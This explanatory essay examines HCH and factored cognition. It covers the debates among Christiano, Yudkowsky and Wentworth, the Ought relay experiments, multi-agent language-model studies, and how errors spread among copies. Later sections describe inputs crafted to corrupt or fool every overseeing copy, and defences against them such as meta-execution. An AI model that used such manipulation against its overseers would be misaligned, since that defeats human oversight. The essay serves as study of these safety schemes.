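Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from what someone can do in 15 minutes with a computer. They can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but if they have never studied physics, they can't learn enough to answer a question about supersymmetry. Now suppose they can hand tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each, and that each of those copies can call on 100 more. Together, these 10,101 people have about 2,500 hours to think, more than a working year. Whether they could answer the physics question depends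 on whether anyone can divide a year of study into 15-minute tasks.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained tasks that are easier than the original. A task is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives the example of a hard physics problem whose parts someone could solve without knowing they related to physics. Ordinary teams also divide their work, but the members usually know what the team is trying to do.

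Goldhaber and Evans call their formulation loose. A stricter one fixes a person, a time limit such as one day, and a maximum message length. On this version, for every question the person could answer well by long deliberation, there is a finite tree of questions in which every copy of the person finishes in time, every message is short enough, and the final answer is at least as good as the one from long deliberation. The copies also have to build the tree themselves, since nobody gives them a plan.

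HCH depends on both conditions because everyone in it does only short tasks. Extra copies won't help if a question has no such tree, or if the tree exists but short-lived people can't find it.

Most of the work in solving a problem may be finding how to divide it. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues gave people standard problem-solving tests with each problem already divided into parts. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), the problems became trivially easy. If harder problems are similar, most of the difficulty in HCH falls on the copies who write the sub-questions. But test problems take minutes, and dividing one that takes years may be much harder.

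Rafael Harth has argued that people usually think of good questions only after answering worse ones. Someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes might begin by assuming there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. They might see only later that they should ask how to construct a new prime from any finite set of primes. In Harth's model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion *c*, so *t* answers multiply it by (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If every answer adds 10%, a copy with time for ten questions multiplies its understanding by 2.6. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each answer, but asks a million questions, multiplies theirs by about 10<sup>43</sup>.

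These figures are only illustrative, and an answer that sums up a thousand years of other copies' work might be worth far more than 10%. A copy can also ask which questions it should ask. Harth doubts that this helps much, because finding the perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem.

### The lawyer and the business owner

Wentworth's main example is a business owner who knows roughly what they want from a contract but knows no law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between customers and mortgage salesmen. Businesses would profit from a general solution, so he takes the lack of one as evidence that the problem is hard.

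Dividing the work is hard partly because neither person knows which of their own facts the other needs. Suppose a baker asks a lawyer to review a draft contract for renting an expensive oven. The contract forbids moving the oven, but the baker hopes to move to a larger shop in two years. The baker doesn't mention this plan because it seems unrelated to the oven, and the lawyer doesn't ask because most clients stay where they are. Someone who knew both the contract and the plan would see the problem immediately.

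Shah's large team of copies would avoid part of this trouble. In HCH, nobody would have to explain the baker's plans to a stranger, because every copy is the baker. But the copies lack legal knowledge, and none of them has a year to acquire it. The example therefore fits the supervision of an AI system better than HCH, because in supervision the system has the expertise and the human knows what they want.

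In 2022 Wentworth broadened the argument in a deliberately one-sided post. He wrote that anyone who had done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at dividing such problems. He didn't expect well-meaning copies to do much better, since most bureaucrats are also decent people who want to help. He accepted that markets and production lines divide some problems well. But a scheme for aligning AI would have to divide nearly every problem that came up, and a single failure might ruin the result.

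Steven Byrnes, a physicist, agreed, based on his experience with engineering teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and develop overlapping knowledge. Byrnes thought that replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and someone who understands only lasers won't think of it.

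Wei Dai objected that human organisations may be a poor guide to HCH, because economists mostly explain wasted effort in firms and markets by people's differing interests, and copies share the same interests. Wentworth answered that even people who want the same thing struggle to find out how their choices burden others. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules. They eventually let everyone do as they liked, provided they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and this greatly reduced the negotiating.

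Copies would have less of this trouble at first, because they all begin with the same knowledge, but it would grow as they learned different things. Shah pointed out that identical copies could work out a detailed procedure once and all follow it, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the case for HCH depends on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. Shah also expected enormous trees to be able to use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he wanted a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

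### Yudkowsky's one-day learners

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky set a more specific test. He imagined copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic and can get as far as understanding algebra in a day, which is as long as each copy runs. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable weights, that table would have a trillion entries.

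Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can get some grasp of second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but to use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, they would need to understand calculus mathematically. Someone without that understanding would be very unlikely to invent a metaphor that could replace it.

This is a sharper form of the doubt about learning calculus in a day that cousin_it raised in the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*. A copy could look up the rules and ask other copies to try every method for solving an equation, which would be slow but might work. It is harder to see how a copy who doesn't know calculus would recognise that a question about the cheapest shape for a water tank calls for calculus.

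Yudkowsky accepted that the copies could carry out a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. But their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but writes fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If one of those replies orders a meal, the person has no say in what is ordered. Similarly, copies who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether they are helping to use it for good or evil.

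Christiano replied that his argument didn't assume that a system must be safe if its parts are. In his view, systems become dangerous when something in them searches hard for the wrong kind of result. He hoped to start with people who do no such searching and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful search, which would leave him with the original problem. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether people can divide cognitive work. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then test them.

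They couldn't test Yudkowsky's own example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. AI systems have since found new algorithms. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known for this case. But the models behind it had learned calculus and much else in training, so its success is little evidence of what copies who start with arithmetic could do.

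Yudkowsky also doubted that amplification could take anyone past their own limits. Suppose a network chooses slightly better moves in Go the longer it runs, but eventually stops improving. Engineers could train a second network to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps, then run it for longer. The second network would reach the same limit sooner, but wouldn't get beyond it.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected that even people who each had only a short time to think would eventually converge on good enough answers. On this view, long deliberation is an upper limit on what HCH can achieve, at least if the lone thinker stays sane. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but wasn't sure that people with an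 IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

### Ramanujan's intuitions

Some people reach results by steps they can't describe. Alex Zhu's example, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Ramanujan often couldn't explain where his results came from, and credited them to his family's goddess.

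Zhu quotes a story about Ramanujan solving a puzzle. On a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. If *n* is between 50 and 500, which house is it? Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer must be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

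Copies can solve the puzzle easily. House *x* balances the street only if *x*<sup>2</sup> equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With one copy for each of the 451 possible values of *n*, the copy who receives 288 will find that 288 × 289/2 = 41,616 = 204<sup>2</sup>, so the answer is house 204. Anyone can check this in a minute. But the copies have solved only one case, and none of them reports anything about continued fractions.

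Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by breaking them into explicit steps, but doubted that they could reproduce his intuitions this way, which he believed universality requires. To be universal, HCH would have to do at least as well as an AI system that proved theorems in Ramanujan's style. One respondent guessed that the copies would have to work out how the system reasoned and then reason in the same way. This might take far more work than running the system, since its methods could be tangled and the copies might need new theory to explain why those methods work. The respondent suggested a weaker requirement, under which HCH labels as suspect any computation it can't understand within a fixed budget. This would make HCH safer, but it would also have to reject a real Ramanujan.

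In an earlier discussion with Zhu and others, Christiano suggested that copies could replace flashes of insight with brute-force search, so that they would only have to recognise a good idea rather than come up with one. As before, the danger is that the search may turn up a bad idea that fools them.

Christiano accepted that some skills exist only in the connections of a trained brain, and that copies without such a skill would have to rebuild it. He thought the important question was whether people who had never learned the skill could still get equally good results. If the result is a theorem, a proof can show whether it is correct. But if a wise person simply sees that some way of life is shallow, copies who lack this sensitivity may have no way to check that judgment.

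### Parallel and sequential work

In the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, a million copies worked one after another, but they could have worked in parallel because the order of the additions doesn't matter. Half a million copies could each add two of the numbers, a quarter of a million could add those results in pairs, and so on, until a single total remained after 20 rounds. The house search also divides well, because someone inspecting one neighbourhood doesn't need to know anything about the others.

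Other calculations appear inherently sequential. One example starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the result, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Each squaring requires the result of the previous one. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion such squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running a home computer for about three and a half years. Faster chips and better software helped, but a thousand more computers would have made little difference. Rivest had a shortcut because he knew the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*, so a calculation may appear sequential only because nobody has found a shortcut.

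Even a little sequential work limits how much time helpers can save. If a tenth of a 100-year project has to be done in order, no number of helpers can finish it in less than ten years. But in HCH, whoever asks a question can wait as long as necessary, so the work only has to split into steps that a copy can finish in a day, starting from what earlier copies wrote.

A chain of copies can therefore do sequential work if the copies can write down the state of the work, meaning everything about it so far that affects what happens next. In Rivest's puzzle, the state is just the latest remainder and the number of squarings left.

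Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) proves that this works even when the state is far too long for anyone to read. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^*p*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the question and *p* is a polynomial. Hubinger considers a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time. To find out what the computer is doing after step *i*, a copy asks what the computer was doing after step *i* − 1 and which symbols were immediately to the left and right of its position, then applies the computer's rules. To find a symbol anywhere else on the tape, a copy asks what was there one step earlier. These questions lead back to step 0, and the copies already know what is on the tape at that step.

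No copy has to read the whole tape. Each handles only a few symbols, a step number and a position, and even the number of step 10<sup>30</sup> has only 31 digits. But the method needs a huge number of copies. The number of questions can more than double with each step, so a computation of 100 steps could require over 10<sup>30</sup> questions. This isn't a problem in a thought experiment with unlimited copies.

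The proof applies to computations whose state is a list of symbols and whose next step follows from a simple rule. A researcher's thinking isn't in that form, so the limits of notes in a relay still apply. If catching up on the notes takes two days, copies who live for a week have five days for new work, so the project requires 40% more labour, and copies who live for one day do no new work at all. There is also more to catch up on the longer the inquiry runs.

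Christiano's answer was to divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory consists of two conditions that reality must satisfy, one copy can represent the first condition and another the second. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, because intuition mainly helps them reach conclusions that formal methods would also reach, but more slowly. But he said it was an open question whether people could spread the state of an inquiry across many short-lived minds in this way.

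### Experiments with people

The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested a game to measure how much people lose by working in short turns. Each player has ten minutes to work on a programming problem before passing it on. Shlegeris expected some programming tasks to take less than twice as long as usual this way. But he thought that translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, without translation software, would be impossible in ten-minute turns. He admitted that this example was unfair, since the translation would take him a long time anyway.

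Goldhaber and Evans ran the game with Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. In 48 hours of work in total, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

The low success rate is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The 48 hours amounted to 288 turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many of the problems got little more time in relay than they would have from an individual. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay.

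On one problem, 41 players made a lot of progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. On another, the notes became so messy that players spent later turns tidying them. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, a task that was self-contained in the way the hypothesis requires.

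A participant gave Wentworth a bleaker account, in which the notes were mostly useless and someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought the failure had been predictable. But Goldhaber and Evans also describe a problem on which players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. Shah had predicted that players would struggle with the relay. He guessed that a problem he could solve in five hours would take more than 250 hours in relay, or 1,500 players, though he thought 45-minute problems were much more realistic.

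Unlike the copies in HCH, the relay's players were different people, worked in a single chain and could all see the original problem. Copies would find one another's notes easier to follow, and a tree would let each of them concentrate on one part. On the other hand, the players already knew how to program, so the relay didn't test whether people can pass on a skill that takes longer than one turn to learn.

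Notes may be useful even if they don't convey understanding. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment in which chains of people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels improved along each chain without people getting better at understanding why. When people also passed on their theories, the next person tended to try a narrower range of changes. Copies might therefore make progress on a practical problem that none of them understands, provided they can measure the result as easily as the speed of a wheel.

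A second experiment tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

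The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so they couldn't tell from the claim alone whether it was true. Ought had enough judgments to evaluate the full arguments for 49 claims. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. With quotations but no subclaims, it was right 65% of the time, and Ought couldn't tell whether the difference was real. Ought had also chosen the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy for the full arguments fell as low as 55%, partly because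 judges disagreed widely about the same step.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, although no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees to help with these cases.

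The experiment tested whether judges could check a division that somebody else had made. The experts who divided each argument had read the whole review, which nobody in HCH could do with a long inquiry. They also picked claims that suited two-level arguments. Ought didn't compare the judges with a single person who had the same total time and could read everything.

Harth saw an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't studied, if each person worked for at most 30 minutes. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage it either, unless they had help from automation. But he thought Ought had chosen difficult tasks because success on them would be informative, so failure wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

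### Language models that delegate to themselves

Language models avoid two weaknesses of these experiments, because copies of a model are identical and researchers can give different arrangements the same total computation. They often measure computation in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes an early trial that used decomposition to help GPT-3 with complex arithmetic tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, although people have known for centuries how to divide arithmetic into smaller steps.

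In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab let a language model choose how to divide its work. The model keeps a long document outside its working memory, writes code to search it, and can send extracts to other model calls. One task was to find every pair of users in a long list whose entries met certain conditions. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, and 58 when it used the code and the extra calls.

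Most of that gain came without delegation, because GPT-5 scored 44 with the code alone. Delegation mattered more on a task that required classifying and counting many entries, where GPT-5 scored 44 when reading directly, 36 with code alone and 56.5 with code and delegation. But for another model, Qwen3-Coder, delegation lowered the score on questions about large collections of code from 66 to 56. Costs were similar but not equal. Delegation went only one level deep, and GPT-5 delegated to a smaller model rather than to exact copies of itself.

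Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested a much longer task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the current position, the last move and a general strategy, and returned one move. The system selected each move by a vote among several calls, and completed the puzzle without a mistake. Models working alone had typically gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

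This is an almost ideal case for a relay. The moves have to happen in order, but a few lines of text can record everything the next call needs. The result shows that short-lived workers can complete a very long sequence when the state is this easy to write down. Whether they could have found the method themselves remains untested, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves.

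For problems that are harder to divide, the most useful studies give teams and single agents equal resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations, with the same tools and matched token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a company separately, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task based on crafting objects in Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. On web research, the best kind of team did only about 9% better.

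In 2026 Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela compared single models with teams of models on questions that require combining several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. With the same number of thinking tokens, single models did as well as teams or better. Tran and Kiela's explanation starts from a result in information theory, that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Passing messages between agents can therefore lose information but never add any. This favours a single reasoner who makes full use of everything they have read. But if the reasoner overlooks or confuses things in a long text, several readers with short extracts may do better.

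*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a single model could match teams of copies by playing each role in turn in one conversation. The single model also used less computation, because it didn't have to process the same background again for every copy. This holds at least for tasks short enough to fit in one conversation.

Teams look more impressive when they can use extra computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test of research tasks. However, such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate test of web research, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Someone defending HCH may not mind the extra computation, because HCH has unlimited labour. But the comparison doesn't show that dividing work is better than letting one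 mind do the same amount.

In 2026, a project by Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic came closer to a long relay. Sixteen Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions they produced about 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel. Each session began without memories of earlier ones, so the agents relied on the existing code, a large set of tests and notes about progress. Unlike the 41 volunteers, they had tests that could reveal bugs left over from earlier sessions.

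The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. When they turned to the Linux kernel, which is one large task, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files, so that different agents could look for bugs in different files. The agents could complete the pieces, but a human who saw the whole project had to find this way of dividing it.

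The pattern across tasks probably holds for humans too, since people also find it easier to divide up separate inspections than a plan in which every step depends on the last. The scores are harder to apply to humans, because a model that starts without memories of a project still knows calculus and several programming languages, whereas Yudkowsky's learner has to start from arithmetic. Models also read much faster than people. The list in the pairs task was about 32,000 tokens long, perhaps 24,000 words, which would take a person more than an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute.

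Models can also pass on the state of their thinking more easily than people can. When a model reasons in text, a fresh copy that receives the complete transcript can continue almost as if it had written the transcript itself. People have no comparable record of their thinking. Someone who has thought about privacy for 20 years can write down the arguments that persuaded them, but probably not everything that made those arguments persuasive. A copy who reads the notes the next morning may follow every step without coming to care about privacy in the same way.

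## Do copies correct one another's errors or spread them?

If written notes can't make a copy care about privacy, they may also fail to pass on a bad idea. But copies can do long tasks only if they learn a good deal from one another's answers, and the same learning also spreads mistakes.

### One copy's epiphany

In an online discussion of Christiano's schemes, one participant sketched a possible proof that a system of short-lived copies can't lose its values. Suppose the copies are of a person called Som, and almost no page of text he would normally come across could corrupt his values within an hour. Then a copy who reads such a page writes a harmless reply, the copy who reads that reply also keeps his values, and so on through any number of copies.

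Wei Dai, who also doubted that a sealed community would keep its standards, thought the argument could fail in several places. A model of Som and a crude search for text that sways him might be enough to produce a page that corrupts him, without superhuman intelligence. Once people have read the system's output, which isn't ordinary text, the argument no longer covers the questions they write. An attacker could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to compose a corrupting page.

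Dai's main objection is that the copies could corrupt one another even without an attacker. To match what a person could do in days or years, they have to send one another information, and one of them might pass on a philosophical epiphany that is both wrong and corrupting. If this happened only by chance, someone could run the whole process many times with small random differences and average the results. But Som may be prone to certain bad arguments, either by nature or because life as a copy is so strange. Most of the runs would then go wrong in the same way, and averaging them would make the error look well supported.

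The participant who had sketched the proof called these objections reasonable and had no good response. Another said that the point about the epiphany summed up why they didn't rely on human reasoning. Dai thought a rigorous argument would require a deep understanding of how philosophical reasoning works, and wasn't optimistic that anyone would gain one. In a separate exchange with Dai, Christiano guessed that good reasoners need "a cognitive immune system".

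### Christiano's virus

Christiano considered an extreme case in the essay that introduced considered judgment. Suppose there is an answer V that makes anyone who reads it give V as their own answer, whatever they were working on. If J returns V for every question, a person who consults J reads V and then writes V. Reconsidering changes nothing, so this J is a fixed point and meets the definition of considered judgment, even though its answers are worthless.

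Christiano thought this unlikely because people can answer some questions without looking anything up, and they wouldn't answer those with V. He also wasn't sure that any text could have such an effect. He found weaker versions more plausible, especially when copies search through huge numbers of candidate answers and keep the most impressive one, or when questions depend on each other in a circle. If close scrutiny couldn't catch these failures, he would restrict the method to well-founded questions, which never form circles.

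Bad ideas can spread even then. Suppose each copy reads ten answers from the level below, and one copy in a million goes wrong on its own. If a corrupted answer has a 5% chance of corrupting its reader, the share of corrupted copies settles at about two in a million. If the chance is 20%, the share roughly doubles with each level at first, reaching one in 1,000 after ten levels and about half after 20, then levels off at 84%. With ten answers per copy, corruption spreads widely only if the chance is above 10%. Above that threshold, making the original mistakes rarer delays the spread but doesn't prevent it.

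An idea that overwhelms one person may leave another unmoved. Copies lack this protection, much as a field of genetically identical potatoes has little protection against blight.

Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail, by carrying each signal on several lines and repeatedly taking majority votes. The components that take the votes can also fail, but with votes of three, the right signal survives as long as each vote independently malfunctions less than one time in six. Above that rate, the votes add errors faster than they remove them, and the output is eventually no better than a coin toss. Christiano suggested that how reliably copies check work might likewise help explain the threshold between a four-year-old and an adult.

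### Voting on every step

Long chains of reasoning require very reliable steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is right throughout with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. Now suppose three copies do each step and the majority decides. A step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

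so the whole chain succeeds about 74% of the time. This calculation assumes that the copies' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but one question in 1,000 misleads all of them. However many copies vote, the chain can't then succeed more often than 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%.

| Copies voting on each step | Chain succeeds if all errors are independent | Chain succeeds if one question in 1,000 misleads every copy |
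|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| Many more | Almost 100% | 37% |

Christiano proposed a version of voting for questions without a single right answer, as part of what he called reliability amplification. Three reasoners talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each reasoner has a small chance *ε* of having gone bad, the chance that two have is roughly 3*ε*<sup>2</sup>, which is small enough to ignore. The important case is therefore one bad reasoner and two good ones. The procedure helps if the good ones can recognise good proposals better than chance.

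He needed such a step because delegation makes reasoning less reliable. Someone who depends on ten answers, each with a 1% chance of being bad, has nearly a 10% chance of receiving at least one bad answer. He hoped to alternate delegation, which increases ability but reduces reliability, with voting, which does the reverse. Suppose each round of delegation multiplies the error rate by about ten and is followed by a vote of three. An initial error rate of one in 1,000 falls to about three in 10,000 after one round and keeps falling, while a rate of one in 100 rises to about one in 40 and keeps rising. The threshold is roughly one in 300, so this method can only help reasoners who are already quite reliable.

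Christiano listed several reasons why voting on actions is harder than voting on the output of a circuit. Good reasoners may choose different answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and good reasoners can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the risk below 1%. The reasoners also need similar abilities, because a bad reasoner who is much cleverer than the others could steer them towards a failure they can't foresee. And they have less time to think about the problem, because they spend some of their time criticising one another's proposals.

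When a plan has several stages, three reasoners may each propose a different first move because they have different strategies in mind. Once the group picks one move, the reasoner who proposed it may be the only one who knows how to continue. If that reasoner later goes wrong, the others can't take over unless the group has developed a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

Exact copies avoid some of these problems because they have equal abilities and a similar idea of a good plan, but they also make similar mistakes. A reader of Christiano's proposal observed that when the reasoner usually gets a question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of error, a majority vote of three independent copies is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

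### How much one person's second guess is worth

Two copies that start in exactly the same state and receive the same question in the same surroundings may give the same answer, in which case a vote adds nothing. For a vote to help, someone has to vary the wording, the order of the evidence or the method each copy tries. How much this helps depends on how correlated the copies' errors remain.

Suppose *n* copies each estimate a quantity. Each copy's error has variance *s*<sup>2</sup>, a measure of its typical squared size, and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

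*s*<sup>2</sup>(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging the answers of more copies reduces only the error that the copies don't share. If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.6, ten copies leave 64% of a single copy's error variance, a hundred leave 60.4%, and a million leave about 60%. Two people with independent errors of the same variance would do better than the million copies, leaving 50%.

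Nobody can measure *r* for copies of a person, but researchers have asked the same person the same question more than once. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had 428 people guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then made an unannounced request for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging the two helped about a tenth as much as averaging with someone else's guess when the second guess came immediately, and about a third as much when it came three weeks later.

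In 2018 Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem published a much larger study, based on 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated how many objects were in a large container, and many guessed repeatedly. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and again it helped more when time had passed between the guesses. But averaging a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. If different people's errors were independent, this would imply that *r* is about a half.

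These guesses are the closest real-life equivalent of the opinions of several copies, since they come from one mind with the same knowledge and habits. Copies would probably do worse in one respect, because they all start from the same moment. That is more like guessing again immediately than after three weeks, when a person may have forgotten the first guess. But copies have a day to think and can deliberately approach the question in different ways. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to date historical events, then to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy about half as much as averaging the first answer with another person's.

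The Tower of Hanoi experiment also suggests that copies can remove one another's slips by voting. Every vote was among calls to the same model, and its errors on such a simple step were mostly random. Copies of a tired accountant would probably catch one another's addition errors in the same way, but they would be much less likely to catch an assumption the accountant had never thought to question.

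### Inputs that fool every copy

Voting does not protect against a text that fools every copy. Christiano proposed security amplification to make such texts harder to find. He measures a reasoner's security by how hard it is to construct an input that makes them behave badly, and he wanted each round to multiply that difficulty.

His method was meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Suppose a person goes badly wrong on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". A copy interpreting a sentence that contains it receives only a description, such as "a sentence made up of these words", with a reference to another copy for each word. By questioning those copies, it can learn that the sentence denies that someone is doing something, without any copy reading the phrase. The copies don't have to know which phrase is dangerous, and they choose their wording partly at random so that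 an attacker can't easily steer them into writing it.

Arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano suggested that a person has judged an argument badly if, once they fully understood how it had persuaded them, they would not think it should have. So one copy could examine a record of the steps by which others came to accept the conclusion, without taking in the argument itself. If a step looks suspicious, more copies could break it down further.

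But an argument might convince the copies, then those who examine how the first group was convinced, and so on at every later stage. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example and wasn't sure such an argument would count as a flaw, since the person would endorse being persuaded by it at every level. However, Som's mistaken epiphany could work this way, in which case the copies couldn't tell it from a discovery.

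Some judgments rest on an intuition that nobody can break down further. For example, a thought experiment about torture may frighten a person into an irrational answer. Christiano would have copies consider many variants of the case, look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable there, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. This could expose a reaction that depends on an odd detail, but not a prejudice that affects every variant.

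Christiano tried meta-execution during a programming project and became more optimistic about it. He later noted that it can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. One objection is that the input might contain a hidden harmful program. The copies could carry it out without knowing what it did, even if each saw very little, as in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

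### Answers that don't fit together

Copies working on different questions may also contradict one another without noticing. Suppose one copy, asked whether a dam will fail this year, estimates a 60% chance that it will, and another, asked whether it will hold, estimates a 60% chance that it will. Someone who trusted both might pay £60 for a bet that returns £100 if the dam fails, and another £60 for a bet that returns £100 if it holds. They would spend £120 and get back £100 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

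*Epistemology of HCH* describes alignment researcher Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method works like a market in which many simple strategies bet on the statements, prices serve as probabilities, and strategies that lose money lose influence. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who published the method in 2016, proved that no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Contradictions that such a strategy could exploit forever therefore disappear in time.

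HCH has no such guarantee. Its copies are consistent only if the person thinks to compare related answers and knows how to reconcile them. Another theorem is that a logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs more than its present ones. Demski pointed out that HCH enlarges the thinking of a fixed person at a fixed moment, and doesn't let that person learn better ways to answer questions. In the comparison, the whole tree counts as a single moment of thought. Demski suggested that similar guarantees might follow from assuming that the person eventually notices and repairs any Dutch book that is easy enough to compute, but nobody has proved this.

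A respondent to Demski argued that logical induction improves by trial and error, so bad strategies can do harm a limited number of times before they lose influence. A sufficiently wise person in HCH might suppress them earlier. Demski thought deliberation was less distinct from trial and error, because people also weigh rival hypotheses and shift their confidence while they deliberate.

Checking that the copies' answers are consistent also can't reveal an error that every copy shares. If the person has always trusted engineers too much, one copy may give the dam a 1% chance of failing and another a 99% chance of holding. These answers are consistent even if the true risk is 20%.

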